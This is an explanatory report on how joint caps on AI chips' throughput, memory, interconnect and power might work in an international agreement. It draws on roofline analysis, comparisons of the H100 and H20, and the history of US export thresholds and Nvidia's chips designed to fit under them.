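# Joint limits on the throughput, memory, interconnect and power of AI hardware

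## What would a cap on several hardware dimensions limit?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the multiplications and additions that make up almost all the work of training and running AI models. Companies link thousands of these chips in data centres. The chips a country holds largely determine how large a model its developers can train, and how many people or software agents that model can serve. If governments ever agree to limit AI development, hardware is one of the first things they might count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the practical reasons: chips are physical objects, frontier developers need them, big data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

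The Board also observed that one can measure computing resources by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. A chip can be strong in one of these and weak in another. A cap on throughput alone leaves a country free to build up the rest. A joint cap would limit throughput, memory, interconnect and power, so that a gain in one could not make up for a limit on another.

### Four dimensions of one chip

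The figures below describe one example, Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which is the processor in the company's newest data-centre racks. Nvidia publishes all of them except the power rating, which comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

| Dimension | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic throughput, dense | 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits; 17,500 trillion at 8 bits; 35,000 trillion at 4 bits |
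| Memory capacity | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB per second |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 3 TB per second to the other chips in its rack; 0.45 TB per second over the wider network |
| Power | 2.3 kW |

Arithmetic throughput is the number of calculations a chip can do per second. It depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster but less precisely when they use fewer bits for each number. It also depends on whether one counts dense operations, where the chip performs every multiplication, or sparse ones, where it skips zeros. Nvidia's advertised figure of 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin is for sparse operations.

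Throughput largely determines how long a training job takes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One Rubin running at its 8-bit peak would need more than eleven years to perform that many, and a rack of 72 would need about two months. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the peak.

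Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads all the prompt's tokens (short pieces of text) in parallel. Each parameter that the chip fetches from memory is used for many tokens at once, so throughput usually limits the speed. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every new token, and it spends most of its time waiting for them.

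Engineers describe this with the roofline model. If *P* is a chip's peak throughput, *B* its memory bandwidth and *I* the number of operations the job performs per byte fetched, then

$$\text{attainable throughput} = \min(P,\ B \times I).$$

The two terms are equal when *I* = *P*/*B*, which is about 208 operations per byte for Rubin at 16 bits. Decode for a single user performs about one operation per byte, because each two-byte parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so the chip uses about half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. Llama 3 70B occupies 140 GB at 16 bits, and decode reads all of it for each token. Rubin can read 140 GB about 137 times a second, so one user gets at most about 137 tokens a second, however much arithmetic the chip can do.

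Operators partly avoid this by serving many users in one batch, since each parameter fetched then serves all of them. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model rereads at every step. Users can't share these caches, and Patel and Singh conclude that the attention part of decode, which reads the cache, stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

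The cache is also why memory capacity matters separately from bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 42.9 GB of cache, so a single Rubin can hold the model and at most three such conversations. Training also requires extra capacity, because the chips must hold gradients (the corrections to each parameter) and other working data as well as the parameters. Almost all of this fast memory is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor. It has been in short supply since 2025, and Patel and Singh report that the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

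Frontier models are far too big for one chip, so they depend on the interconnect between chips. During training, chips must keep exchanging gradients, and slow links leave them idle. Sending text takes far less bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other while giving the group only enough external bandwidth to carry tokens, not gradients. Such a group could answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run.

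Interconnect matters for serving models as well as for training them. Most frontier models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, or experts. This saves arithmetic, but all the experts have to sit in memory, usually spread over many chips. NVIDIA argues in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that serving these models well takes 72 chips on one fast link, where its older Hopper generation had eight. NVIDIA sells the 72-chip racks, so its claim deserves some skepticism, though the engineering reason is sound.

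A power cap limits how many chips a site can run and how hard it can run them. It limits memory traffic as well as arithmetic, because much of the power goes to moving data. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed.

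A power cap also needs a careful definition. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI counts each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously, and warns that a whole data centre typically draws about twice the sum of its chips' ratings. At that ratio, 40,000 Rubins would need about 184 MW, but Nvidia fits that many into a 100 MW design, or 2.5 kW per chip with everything included. Either that design has very small overheads or its chips run well below their rating. Two governments that agreed to a "100 MW" cap could therefore have quite different numbers of chips in mind.

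### Counting throughput in one number

Because throughput varies with the number format, a rule has to fix which format counts. The usual solution is total processing performance, or TPP, from American export rules. The agency that licenses such exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defined it as dense operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in the operation. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

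$$989.5 \times 16 \approx 15{,}832.$$

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest score. Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, so its TPP is 140,000. Performance density, which the American rules also use, is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres.

People who compare whole fleets tend to prefer a more tangible unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the throughput of one H100 (about 15,840 TPP). The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

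A chip's value in H100-equivalents can depend on the number format. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations and says the choice of format seldom matters, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Rubin is an exception, since it is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. It equals about 4 H100s at 16 bits and about 8.8 at 8 bits or by TPP. This difference could determine whether a group of chips is regulated under a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a 2025 book that opposes the building of superintelligence. The draft regulates any group above 16 H100-equivalents, and it defines the unit both as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and as a TPP of 15,840. The two definitions agree for the H100, but it takes four Rubins to cross the threshold by the first and only two by the second. Two is presumably the right reading, because the draft adds up clusters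 by TPP.

### Joint ceilings, weighted indexes and triggers

A cap on several hardware properties can take two basic forms. Joint ceilings set a separate limit on each property, and a party must meet all of them at the same time. A weighted index combines the properties into one number and limits only that number.

An index could average a chip's throughput and memory bandwidth, each measured relative to a reference chip, and cap the result at 1. The reference chip would score 1, and so would a chip with 0.4 times its throughput and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth, so the index would allow both. But the second chip could be up to 1.6 times as fast in decode, where speed depends on memory bandwidth. An index fixes how much of one property can offset another, and that ratio will be wrong for some kinds of work. Joint ceilings of 1 on each property would block the second chip, however low its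 throughput.

The United States had a version of this problem when its export rules rated computers by a single score, composite theoretical performance. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), published in the Federal Register, explains that officials replaced the score because it rated systems made from cheap, widely available microprocessors as highly as special-order vector machines that mattered far more for national security.

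When an agreement caps several totals across a whole fleet, usually only one of the caps is binding. Suppose it allowed each side a million H100-equivalents of throughput and 200 MW of data-centre power. A country buying only Rubins, in Nvidia's own layout, would reach the power cap at 80,000 chips, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The throughput cap would have no effect until more efficient chips arrived.

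Any such rule also needs a trigger, the condition for it to apply, and its effect depends heavily on whether the trigger joins its thresholds with "and" or "or". If a rule applies only to chips that exceed both of two thresholds, a designer can avoid it by keeping one specification within its threshold and raising the other as far as engineering permits. If it applies to chips that exceed either threshold, the designer must keep both specifications within their thresholds to avoid it.

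The 2023 American rule has examples of both. One clause covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 *and* a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a 600 mm² die has a density of 6.7, so the clause covers it. On a 700 mm² die, the same throughput gives a density of 5.7, which is below the clause's threshold, though a companion paragraph then covers the chip on easier terms. An older-style entry in the same rule covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second *or* exchange 150 GB per second with other chips. A chip above the throughput threshold is still covered if its links are slowed.

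Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), American officials have considered certain chip exports to China case by case instead of expecting to refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 *and* memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. As with a joint ceiling, exceeding either figure is enough to lose the easier treatment, so "and" in this permission has the same effect as "or" in a prohibition. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule sets no thresholds for these. It also limits quantity by throughput, as the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

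### Export thresholds and agreed limits

That rule is good evidence about how to write a hardware metric but a poor model of an agreement. An export threshold is a condition that one state places on what another can buy. It does not limit the seller's own chips, and the Bureau describes the purpose of its policy as maintaining American technological superiority. The Bureau also issued the January revision as a final rule, with no advance notice or comment period. A limit that both sides accept would cover the chips each already owns or makes at home, and neither could rewrite it alone. Unlike an export rule, it would also require each side to believe that the ceilings restrain the other about as much as itself.

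No treaty currently caps AI hardware. The United States and China have started to discuss AI, but not hardware limits. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

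Published proposals for stricter agreements mostly count only arithmetic. The If Anyone Builds It draft uses link speed only to help decide which chips belong to one cluster. One of Scher and Thiergart's example goals is a threshold on the total operations in a training run, and they treat low-bandwidth external links as a way to check compliance with it.

Some evidence suggests that measuring only arithmetic throughput misses much of the growth in AI capacity. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit throughput had grown 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster interconnects are plausible causes of the gap, but part of it may come from software, which a cap on hardware would not limit.

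However, each added limit gives states more to negotiate and check. Checking a single chip model is feasible. The January rule requires an independent American laboratory to confirm TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity before export, and lets it test a sample from each batch. Checking the chip fleets of two rival states is much harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for verification devices attached to or built into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Whether ceilings on memory, interconnect and power are worth adding to one on throughput depends first on how far a country could get around the throughput ceiling without them.

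## How can more of one dimension make up for a limit on another?

If a country's throughput is capped, how much it gains from more memory, interconnect or power depends on the work its chips do. Extra memory bandwidth adds almost nothing for training, but for decode, a fleet of chips that Nvidia has already sold could do about eight times as much work as another fleet with the same total throughput.

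### The time a job takes

The roofline model gives the speed a chip can reach. Substitution is easier to see if one rewrites the model in terms of time and adds a term for the links between chips. Suppose a job performs *F* operations, moves *M* bytes between memory and processor, and sends *N* bytes to other chips. If the chip has throughput *P*, memory bandwidth *B* and interconnect bandwidth *W*, then

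$$\text{time} \ \geq\ \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{M}{B},\ \frac{N}{W}\right).$$

Each term is the time the job would take if the other two parts of the hardware were infinitely fast. Doubling the throughput halves the first term, but if the second term is the largest, the job takes as long as before.

Chips can usually calculate and move data at the same time, so real jobs come fairly close to this minimum, according to *All About Rooflines*, from the Google DeepMind engineers' online textbook How To Scale Your Model. If a chip did everything one step after another, the time would be the sum of the three terms, at most three times the minimum. An H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its advertised throughput, according to the same textbook.

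The first two terms are equal when *F*/*M*, the job's operations per byte, equals *P*/*B*. This is the crossover from memory-limited to throughput-limited work. For an H100 at 16 bits, *P*/*B* is 989.5 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte.

At 16 bits, each token in a batch adds about one operation per byte, so an H100 needs to process roughly 295 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. A prompt of a few thousand tokens is well above that.

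The same test works for links. How To Scale Your Model calculates a crossover of about 4,400 operations per byte sent for a chip that performs 197 trillion operations per second and has a 45 GB/s link. The crossover for the same chip's memory is 240 operations per byte fetched. A job spread over several chips therefore needs to do many more operations per byte sent than per byte fetched to avoid being limited by data transfer.

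### An H100 against an H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China with throughput low enough to stay under the American export thresholds of the time, but gave it the memory and interconnect of a top chip.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, 16 bits, dense | 989.5 trillion/s | 148 trillion/s | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 119% |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
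| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| Power rating | 700 W | 400 W | 57% |
| Crossover, operations per byte | 295 | 37 | 13% |

The H20 therefore has about 15% of the H100's speed on throughput-limited work and about 119% on memory-limited work.

To produce one token with a model that has 70 GB of weights, such as Llama 3 70B stored at 8 bits per parameter, a chip must read all 70 GB and perform about 140 billion operations. The reading takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.47 on the H20. The longer of the two steps limits the speed, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second from the H100 and 57 from the H20.

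Batching favours the H100 because users share each reading of the weights, but every user adds arithmetic. If one counts only the weights, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, with a total of about 2,100 tokens a second. The H100 overtakes it at about 45 users, and its throughput keeps rising until it reaches 14,000 tokens a second at 295 users.

But the users' key-value caches also take up memory. Patel and Singh estimate that a 4,000-token conversation with this model needs a 1.3 GB cache. After loading the weights, one H100 has room for about seven such conversations and one H20 for about 20, so neither can serve 45 users unless the model is spread over several chips. Even in larger groups of chips, reading the caches limits the H100's throughput. Once conversations average more than roughly 6,000 tokens, with caches stored at 16 bits, the H20 produces more tokens at any batch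 size. Some newer models, including DeepSeek's, compress the cache about tenfold, which shifts the advantage back towards the H100.

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted H20 exports stopped, wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running models rather than training them), a figure it took from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. The figure almost exactly matches the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, so it applies to memory-limited decode and can't be right for prefill.

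Training, however, takes much longer on H20s than on H100s. IFP estimated that Tencent would need four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on 2,700 H20s, depending on how efficiently it used them. At the same efficiencies, 2,700 H100s would take 17 to 38 days.

These figures show how loose a ceiling on throughput alone could be. If it allowed a million H100-equivalents, a country could hold a million H100s, or 6.7 million H20s with eight times the total memory and memory bandwidth. At IFP's figure of about $12,000 each, the H20s would cost about $80 billion, less than Amazon or Alphabet plans to invest this year. If the agreement also capped the chips' rated power at 700 MW, enough for the million H100s, the country could hold only 1.75 million H20s, and its advantage in memory bandwidth would shrink from eightfold to about twofold. Removing the rest would require a ceiling on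 memory bandwidth itself.

### More chips for weaker chips

The most obvious way to make up for a limit on each chip is to buy more chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Chinese companies could use the H200, an H100 with better memory, to match the best American training clusters of the time at about 50% higher cost. In a related analysis of the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, IFP put the extra cost at about 20%. Even gaming cards could substitute for data-centre chips in some work, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

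In training, interconnect sets the point where adding chips stops helping. Consider the simplest arrangement, in which every chip holds a copy of the model and handles an equal share of each batch. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If *n* chips share a batch of *K* tokens, each spends 6*K*/(*nP*) seconds per parameter on arithmetic. The chips must then add up their gradients and distribute the result, which at 16 bits means each chip sends about four bytes per parameter and takes 4/*W* seconds. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange as long as

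$$nP < 1.5\,K\,W.$$

The left side is the total throughput of the group. The right side depends only on the batch size and the speed of each chip's link, so the throughput of an individual chip does not affect the limit. With a batch of 16 million tokens and 50 GB/s per chip, the limit is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is about 1,200 H100s or 8,100 H20s. Operators can raise the limit about eightfold by having the eight chips in each server first combine their gradients over faster links. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* warns that past the limit, the job is communication-bound and adding chips brings poor returns.

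Weaker chips can almost completely replace stronger ones in training, provided each has a good link, which is a reason to limit interconnect as well as throughput. The replacement fleet also needs several times as many cables and switches, which adds to the cost even without a limit on interconnect.

When decoding for a single user, the time chips spend exchanging results limits how much adding more of them can help. Splitting Llama 3 70B over more chips lets them read the weights in parallel, but they have to exchange results about twice in each of the model's 80 layers. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the 160 exchanges take 1.6 milliseconds per token, which limits that user to 625 tokens a second however many chips are added. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) treats this synchronisation overhead as a basic limit on inference, alongside memory bandwidth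 and capacity.

### Recomputation for memory capacity

During training, a chip normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass because calculating the gradients requires them. To save memory, it can discard most of them and recompute them later. The forward pass accounts for about two of the six operations that training performs per parameter per token, so repeating all of it adds about a third to the arithmetic.

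Recomputation saves memory only for data that the chip can derive from other data. It can't recompute the parameters, or the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each one. In a common setup, the parameters, gradients and averages take 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Storing that much takes the memory of at least 14 H100s, not counting any intermediate results. The developer can spread the data over more chips, but then needs more interconnect bandwidth.

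In inference, an operator can delete the cache of a user who has stopped typing and rebuild it when the user returns. For a 4,000-token conversation with the 70 GB model, rebuilding takes at least 0.3 seconds on an H100 and 1.9 seconds on an H20. Rebuilding the cache during decode would be far too slow, because the chip would have to process the entire conversation again for every new token.

### Larger linked groups for weaker chips

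Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to use a chip's full arithmetic capacity, but linking many chips together can recover much of the unused capacity. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so each expert receives only one thirty-second of the tokens in a batch. They estimate that an ordinary model with 4-bit weights needs about 148 simultaneous users to saturate an H100, while R1 needs about 4,700. But an eight-chip server has memory for the caches of only about 2,200 users with 32,000-token conversations.

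DeepSeek's solution was to spread the experts over 144 H800s, which are H100s with slower links, so that each chip held about two experts and received tokens from thousands of users. The chips then used 20–25% of their arithmetic capacity for useful work, compared with 0.6% on a single server of eight H100s. Yuan and Long are arguing for a small, cheap chip from the company Skymizer, and the single-server comparison suits their argument, but the gap is too large for a different baseline to close.

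The improvement depends on thousands of people or agents using the same model at once. A government running a secret model for a few hundred analysts would gain much less. The gain also shrinks once each chip has enough tokens to work on, and larger groups need more synchronisation. IFP found that the bigger linked groups of Nvidia's Blackwell generation gave up to a fivefold advantage over H200s on the inference work that suited them best, but that most workloads didn't need such large groups. It added that it might be possible to link H200s in the same way, which would remove the advantage. Huawei already sells large linked systems to compensate for weaker chips.

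### Electricity for less efficient chips

Matching one H100's throughput with H20s takes 2.7 kW of rated power, compared with 0.7 kW for the H100. Older chips also need more power for the same throughput. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years, while power consumption doubled only every 15 years. At those rates, a chip four years behind the newest needs nearly six times as much electricity for the same arithmetic.

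A country with cheap, plentiful power can accept that, but it will struggle if it can't connect new sites to the grid, cool them, or make enough of the weaker chips.

Skymizer's HTX-301 card is an extreme case. By Yuan and Long's figures, one card has 512 GB of ordinary server memory, 0.82 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3% of an H100's 16-bit throughput. About 34 cards match the throughput of one H100, and together they have about eight times its memory bandwidth, over 200 times its memory and a power draw of about 11 kW. They would be of little use for training, and each is slow for any one user. A power ceiling would severely restrict a fleet of these cards, while a throughput ceiling would have little effect.

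### Elasticity of substitution

Economists have a standard way to describe how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs, with output held constant, when the ratio of their marginal products changes by 1%. (An input's marginal product is the extra output from a little more of it.) A common formula with a constant elasticity σ is

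$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}P^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}B^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where *Y* is output, and *P* and *B* are throughput and memory bandwidth relative to a reference fleet. The equal weights are only for illustration. If an agreement holds *P* at 1 and the country adds memory bandwidth, output grows as follows:

| Elasticity | 2× bandwidth | 10× bandwidth | Unlimited bandwidth |
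|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 | no limit |

If work uses the dimensions in fixed proportions, capping one is enough to limit output, as long as it is the one the work runs out of first. A throughput cap would stop training from growing but would not limit decode, which has throughput to spare. If the dimensions are perfect substitutes, capping one only makes growth more expensive, and the agreement would have to cap a weighted sum of them. At any elasticity of substitution below 1, the capped dimension eventually limits output, though the country may increase output considerably before then.

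For one job on one chip, the roofline model implies a low elasticity. If calculation and data movement overlap perfectly, the slower one determines the total time and the elasticity is 0. If they don't overlap at all, their times add up, and for a job that spends half its time on each, the result exactly matches the row for an elasticity of 0.5. Real jobs fall between these two cases.

A whole fleet is more flexible than a single chip. An operator can run prefill on chips with high throughput and decode on chips with high memory bandwidth. A developer can also shift effort from training to inference. IFP points out that models now generate training data for other models, that reinforcement learning depends on inference, and that reasoning models give better answers when they produce more tokens. Developers can therefore use memory bandwidth to achieve some of what once required more training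 arithmetic. For a treaty, the elasticity that matters is between a fleet's hardware and what its owner can achieve with AI, which is much harder to estimate than a chip's speed on a fixed job.

The right proportions also change over time, so ceilings based on one year's best chip would probably fit later chips badly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and capacity doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Throughput grew faster, so the number of operations per byte at which Nvidia's chips become throughput-limited has roughly doubled every two and a half years. Recent chips follow this trend less consistently. At 16 bits, Rubin becomes throughput-limited at 208 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100, but at 8 bits its threshold is higher, at about 910 compared with 590.

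### Searching for the best chip a rule allows

A chip designer can also trade one dimension for another within a single chip. In the Princeton paper *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) looked for the best designs that American export rules would permit. They worked out which chip features the limits on TPP, interconnect bandwidth and performance density restrict, then compared how fast different compliant designs would run large language models.

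The best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted baseline chip in prefill and 27% faster in decode. This roughly matches the roofline model. Prefill depends on throughput, which the rules capped, so designers had little room to speed it up. Decode depends on memory bandwidth, which those limits didn't cover.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well a rule's metric predicts performance. Designs with the same theoretical throughput can differ widely in speed, so a regulator who knows only the throughput can't tell which are fast. Combining throughput with constraints on other features of the design made the range of performance 42.4 times narrower in the best case, though other combinations narrowed it less. This is the most direct evidence that a second or third limit can give a regulator information that throughput alone does not.

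Computer models suit this kind of question because they can evaluate many chips that nobody has built and change one feature at a time. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023) released one such tool, LLMCompass, in *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*. It estimates how a chip would perform from a description of its design. Regulators could use this kind of model to search for loopholes before they publish a rule.

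The gains of 4% and 27% are better read as a minimum than as a forecast. The study varied only certain design features, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may think of others, such as new software or much more memory on the processor itself. But some designs that look good in a model would be too expensive to make or too hard to program. The study also compares only single chips doing inference. A buyer who can order seven weaker chips in place of one strong one has far more room to substitute than a designer who must fit everything into one package.

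## What happened when the United States changed its chip thresholds?

Between October 2022 and January 2026, American officials set or changed the export thresholds for AI hardware five times. To keep selling to China, Nvidia responded three times with chips that stayed just inside the new limits. This is the closest thing to a real-world test of substitution, because each time Nvidia kept or added whatever the latest rule did not limit.

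The table shows which of Nvidia's chips needed a licence for sale to China under successive rules. The interconnect figures count traffic in both directions over all of a chip's links, including the link to its host computer.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Interconnect bandwidth, GB/s | October 2022 | October 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 664 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
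| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 464 | Free | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 1,028 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 528 | Free | Licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 1,028 | Free | Free | Licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 1,028 | Licence | Licence | Licence |

### October 2022: throughput and interconnect

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to its control list. A chip needed a licence if it both scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The 600 GB/s did not include traffic to and from memory, so the rule put no limit on memory bandwidth.

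Officials evidently had in mind the A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. It has a TPP of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the GPUs in a server. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. It appeared in November 2022, only a month after the rule, partly because the US government had already restricted the A100 by letter in August. In 2023 Nvidia followed it with the H800, an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 had more than three times the threshold throughput but needed no licence because its NVLink speed was below 600 GB/s.

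The H800's slower links did limited harm to training. NVLink connects only the chips within a server, while traffic between servers goes through network cards, typically at 50 GB/s per chip in each direction. The H800's NVLink bandwidth of 400 GB/s counts both directions, so each chip could still send data at 200 GB/s within a server, four times as fast as between servers. In a training run on thousands of chips, the network between servers usually still limited speed more than NVLink did. Splitting each layer of a model across the chips in a server was harder, because the chips must then exchange data constantly over NVLink.

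Developers could also make up for some of the lost bandwidth with better software and spare arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication. Some of that work would have been necessary on H100s too, but DeepSeek gave up throughput, which the rule had left plentiful, to make better use of the limited bandwidth between chips.

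### October 2023: throughput and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry. It said it had learned that some chips below the old thresholds "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new 3A090 has no interconnect test, so the throughput of the A800 and H800 was enough on its own to require a licence.

The Bureau's account of the interconnect test contradicts the rule it published. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate between chips, the Bureau replied that it was retaining this parameter in the revised 3A090. But the published 3A090 doesn't contain the parameter, which appears only in 3A991, an entry for less sensitive chips, at 150 GB/s. The Bureau may have removed the test from 3A090 because slower links alone had been enough to free the H800 from the old rule.

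The Bureau said it added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller chips that would be equally powerful together. If a company divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the die area, so its performance density would still be 19.4, far above the new limit of 5.92.

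A designer can lower a chip's density by using a larger die, but large dies are expensive. The definition counts only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the kind in most processors since the mid-2010s, so adding cheap, older silicon to the package does not lower the density.

The new 3A090 had two paragraphs. Chips under paragraph *a* needed a licence, which officials expected to refuse for China. Data-centre chips under paragraph *b* could go to China if the exporter notified the Bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days. Each paragraph had two alternative tests, and the H20 failed to meet any of the four:

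| Test | Chips covered | H20: TPP 2,368, density 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP is less than half the threshold |
| 3A090.a.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Density is about half the threshold |
| 3A090.b.1 | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | TPP is too low by 32 |
| 3A090.b.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Density is too low by about 9% |

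The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification. It also had almost the highest throughput that a data-centre chip could have outside 3A090 without using more than one large die. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 mm² of silicon to get its density below 1.6, and standard lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 mm². Below a TPP of 2,400, the density limit was 3.2, so the H20 needed a die of at least 740 mm². Its die was 814 mm².

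Nvidia got below the thresholds by disabling much of the arithmetic hardware on the H100's die. The inactive silicon still counted as die area, which lowered the performance density. Nvidia kept the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and attached six stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of the H100's five.

SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s that year. A million H20s have the throughput of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million. Estimating China's imported computing power from TPP alone would therefore have left out most of these chips' decode capacity.

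Nvidia designed other products just as close to the limits. The L20, a smaller data-centre chip, had a density of about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2. The still smaller L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, against a limit of 1,600. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company sold a version in China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

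### The complaint about complexity

Companies found the 2022 rule hard to follow. One commenter told the Bureau that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms might break it without knowing or "over-comply" by turning down legal business. Another estimated that the new rules affected tens of millions of products, components and pieces of software and technology, each of which someone would have to analyse or label. Others found the throughput score ambiguous because it depended on the number of "operations", a term the industry did not define consistently.

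The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that only a handful of people could understand the rules, but it agreed to simplify them. It considered writing a guide to the calculation and decided to change the calculation instead. The new definition counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as most datasheets do. It also lets exporters use the highest figure that the manufacturer advertises for dense operations, so anyone with a datasheet can now work out a chip's TPP in one line.

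Performance density takes more work to calculate, since few manufacturers publish the area of every die. Commenters had asked for simpler controls, arguing that people follow them better. The Bureau mostly simplified the measurement, but the rule itself became no simpler because the Bureau also added tests to make avoidance harder. An exporter had to compare two scores with four overlapping tests and then check whether the exemption for chips outside data centres applied.

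### December 2024 and April 2025: memory

The H20's main advantage was its memory, and in December 2024 officials added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090. A stack needed a licence if its memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its package area, exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimetre. All the high-bandwidth memory then in production was above this limit. Each stack in the H20 provides about 670 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², or about 6 GB/s per square millimetre.

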